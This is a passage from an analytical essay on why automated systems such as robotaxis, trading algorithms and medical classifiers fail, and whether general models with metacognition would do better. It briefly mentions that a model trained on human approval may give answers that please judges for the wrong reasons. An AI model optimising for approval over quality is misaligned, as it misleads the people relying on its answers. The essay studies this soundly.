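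The lifeboat example also counts against the claim that serious failures must recur. The five premises give us reason to expect that developers will overlook things, but an oversight need not cause serious harm. Knight Capital could have limited its losses without knowing that Power Peg was still on one of its servers.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) examines how well STPA, a hazard analysis method based on Leveson's approach, works for AI. An analyst using STPA starts with the losses people want to prevent, then asks when each action the system can take might lead to one. For a robotaxi, one such action is moving after a collision, so an analyst could have reached Koopman's rule for Cruise's cars this way.

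The flash crash fits Perrow's theory very well, since the selling rule did its damage through its effect on other traders' programs. The theory is less useful for slower failures. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of his book for people in health care, describes a process as tightly coupled if it must finish within a certain period once begun. The software that chose patients by cost used a year of insurance claims and had no such deadline. Leveson's approach covers more cases because it includes organisations. It is hard to test, though, since after an accident an analyst can nearly always find something that better control would have prevented.

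### When other people bear the harm

A company may leave a known flaw alone because it bears only part of the harm. Suppose a flaw does $10 million of harm a year and would cost $3 million a year to fix. A company that bore all the harm would gain $7 million a year by fixing it, but one that bore only a fifth would lose $1 million, because the fix would save it only $2 million.

People may benefit from a shortcut long before anyone is hurt. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes an explosion at a Texas City oil refinery that involved an undersized drum, outdated technology, and alarms and level sensors that did not work. Replacing that equipment would have cost money immediately, while an explosion might never have happened.

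*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the leading AI companies concentrate on artificial measures of how well machines replicate people, and leave decisions to a small group of engineers. It calls for more attention to systems that help people work together. The paper mainly criticizes attempts to build general AI, but its criticism also applies when an engineering team chooses the measure of success on behalf of a hospital or city.

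Courts can make a company pay for some of the harm. In 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay a nine-figure sum, mostly punitive damages, over a 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Developing News*, Tesla's marketing was found to have contributed to an inattentive driver's false sense of security. But the verdict came six years after the crash, which may be too late to influence a manager who wants to release a product this quarter.

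Knight Capital is the clearest evidence that incentives don't fully explain these failures. Its own money was at stake, and it still failed to connect its position limit to anything that could stop its orders. The fund whose algorithm sold into the flash crash also got worse prices for its own investors. Incentives probably explain why companies are slow to fix known problems better than they explain why companies miss problems.

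One collision can support several of these explanations. Cummings says the driverless shuttle and the truck collided because the shuttle could not understand what the truck driver intended. Chanda and Banerjee add that an attendant was on board, but the operating company's policy kept the manual controller locked in a storage compartment during rides. With the controller, he could have moved the shuttle or at least sounded its horn. He shouted, but the truck driver did not hear him.

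The truck driver had seen the shuttle coming and told investigators, "I figured the thing was in control." In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, recalls similar confusion in military aircraft accidents, where pilots were unsure whether they or the computer had control. Software that better interpreted other drivers' behavior might have prevented the shuttle's collision. A rule for using the horn or an unlocked compartment might also have prevented it, and leaving the compartment unlocked would have cost much less than the other two measures.

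### Would a more general model avoid these failures?

If narrow systems fail because they contain too little knowledge, a more general model should fail less. A language model is trained on text about children running out from behind parked cars, roads collapsing in floods and doctors treating asthma patients in intensive care, so it might detect a problem that nobody wrote a rule for.

The owner of a general model can also give it a goal in words instead of a single number. A fund could tell a trading model to sell its shares without disturbing the market, rather than to match 9% of recent volume. The model could then stop selling if it detected that most of the buyers had disappeared. The owner no longer has to list everything that matters, which is the best reason to think that general models could make these failures less common.

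USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don’t Know What They Don’t Know* describes an October 2025 workshop where about 70 people discussed whether foundation models could make vehicles and robots safer. The article identifies overconfidence as a big problem for AI in settings where mistakes can hurt people. A model with more knowledge of the world is still dangerous if it is as confident in its wrong guesses as in its right ones.

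*Why self-driving AI fails when cameras fog up* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) describes tests of Alpamayo, a driving model with 10 billion parameters that gives reasons for its actions, in 1,996 scenarios with eight kinds of sensor corruption. The model often failed unpredictably under noise, fog and extreme lighting. When the corruption changed its explanation, the errors in its planned path rose sharply. The researchers report a correlation of 0.99 between how consistent the explanations were and safety, and suggest that a car could monitor its own explanations for signs of trouble.

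That would be useful, but it would be harder on a real road than in the test, where the researchers could compare the model's explanation for a corrupted image with its explanation for the clean one. A car in fog has no clean image of the same scene. It could compare its explanations for several slightly altered versions of the foggy image, but if the fog hid a pedestrian in all of them, the explanations might be consistent and still be wrong.

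The evidence from medicine and trading is less direct. Foundation models for chest X-rays still used shortcuts in the RoentMod study, and some general-purpose language models deepened the crash in Wang and Saxena's simulation. Neither study tested a general model that had full information about its situation and instructions to consider everyone affected, so such a model might do better.

Cummings doubts that more general AI will help. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that the AI in cars works on the same principles as large language models, since both guess by statistical reasoning. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, she calls generative AI "inherently unreliable" and unsuitable where it could kill people. But statistical guessing does not by itself disqualify a system, because the software in the Swedish breast-screening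 trial also relied on it. It matters more how often a system guesses wrong and whether anything limits the damage.

### Knowing about something and giving it weight

Even a system that models a situation perfectly may not act on all the information it has. In an example with invented numbers, a car is passing parked vehicles near a school at 17 mph. Slowing to 10 mph would remove the risk of hitting a hidden child but take five seconds longer. The planning software multiplies its estimate of that risk by a penalty, in seconds, and slows down only if the result is more than five.

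| Estimated chance of hitting a child | Penalty in seconds | Chance × penalty | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | Slow down |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | Stay at 17 mph |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 | Stay at 17 mph |

If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, a planner that estimates 1 in 1,000,000 has an estimate ten times too low, and broader knowledge could correct it. A planner with the smaller penalty already has the right estimate, so more knowledge would not change how it drives. Both cars go by at 17 mph, so a parent watching from the pavement could not tell which problem each of them had.

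People can also know about something and ignore it. The head of McKean's sales department may know that the factory is short of orders, but if her bonus depends on sales per dollar of selling expense, she has a reason to turn an order down. So general intelligence alone is unlikely to end the pattern, because McKean and Hitch were describing organisations run by people, who had the common sense that today's narrow systems lack.

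General models may still have an advantage over a fixed formula. Developers often train them on people's judgements of which answers are good, and those judgements can reflect concerns nobody thought to list. But people's approval is also a proxy for quality, and Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, warn that an answer may please a human judge for the wrong reasons.

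### Recognising the limits of competence

Johnson and colleagues propose that AI systems should learn to recognise the limits of their own competence. They distinguish strategies for solving a problem, such as rules of thumb, from *metacognitive* strategies for managing those strategies. A system with good metacognition would check whether it had the information a rule requires, choose between rules that conflict, and reject a result that makes no sense.

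In Tempe, a system that monitored itself could have treated its changing labels for the pedestrian as evidence that its classification was unreliable, and slowed the car without ever identifying her as a pedestrian. Cruise's car might have detected the mismatch when its left camera showed someone's legs but its software registered no person in that position.

The Waymo car in Austin detected that it needed help, but it accepted a wrong answer. So a system also needs to judge how far to trust the answers it gets. Johnson and colleagues include this in their proposal, which recommends deferring to other people's expertise only when appropriate.

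Current models seem to have some of these abilities. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Johnson and colleagues call generative models' metacognition rudimentary. They say the models do well on tests of situational competence when the situation is relatively unambiguous. However, a driving system most needs to recognise its limits when a situation is ambiguous.

A system that has learned a shortcut may also be confident when it is wrong. A rule that referred low-confidence cases to a person might not have caught the mistake DeGrave and colleagues' network made with the swapped markers, because the marker had made the network much more confident. A separate check that did not use the marker would have had a better chance of catching it.

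Johnson and colleagues also suggest biasing systems towards inaction, so that they do nothing that risks harm by any of several human standards. This would give some weight to things the owner had not listed, and it would have kept Cruise's car still after the collision. But waiting can also do harm, as it did during the San Francisco power cut, and someone would still have to decide how much each kind of harm matters.

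Johnson and colleagues accept that testing before release has limits, and recommend introducing these systems slowly. That may be difficult if general models make it easier for owners to automate jobs whose results they cannot measure well. For example, a hospital can count the cancers its screening software misses, but would find it much harder to count what a general model running a whole ward had failed to do.
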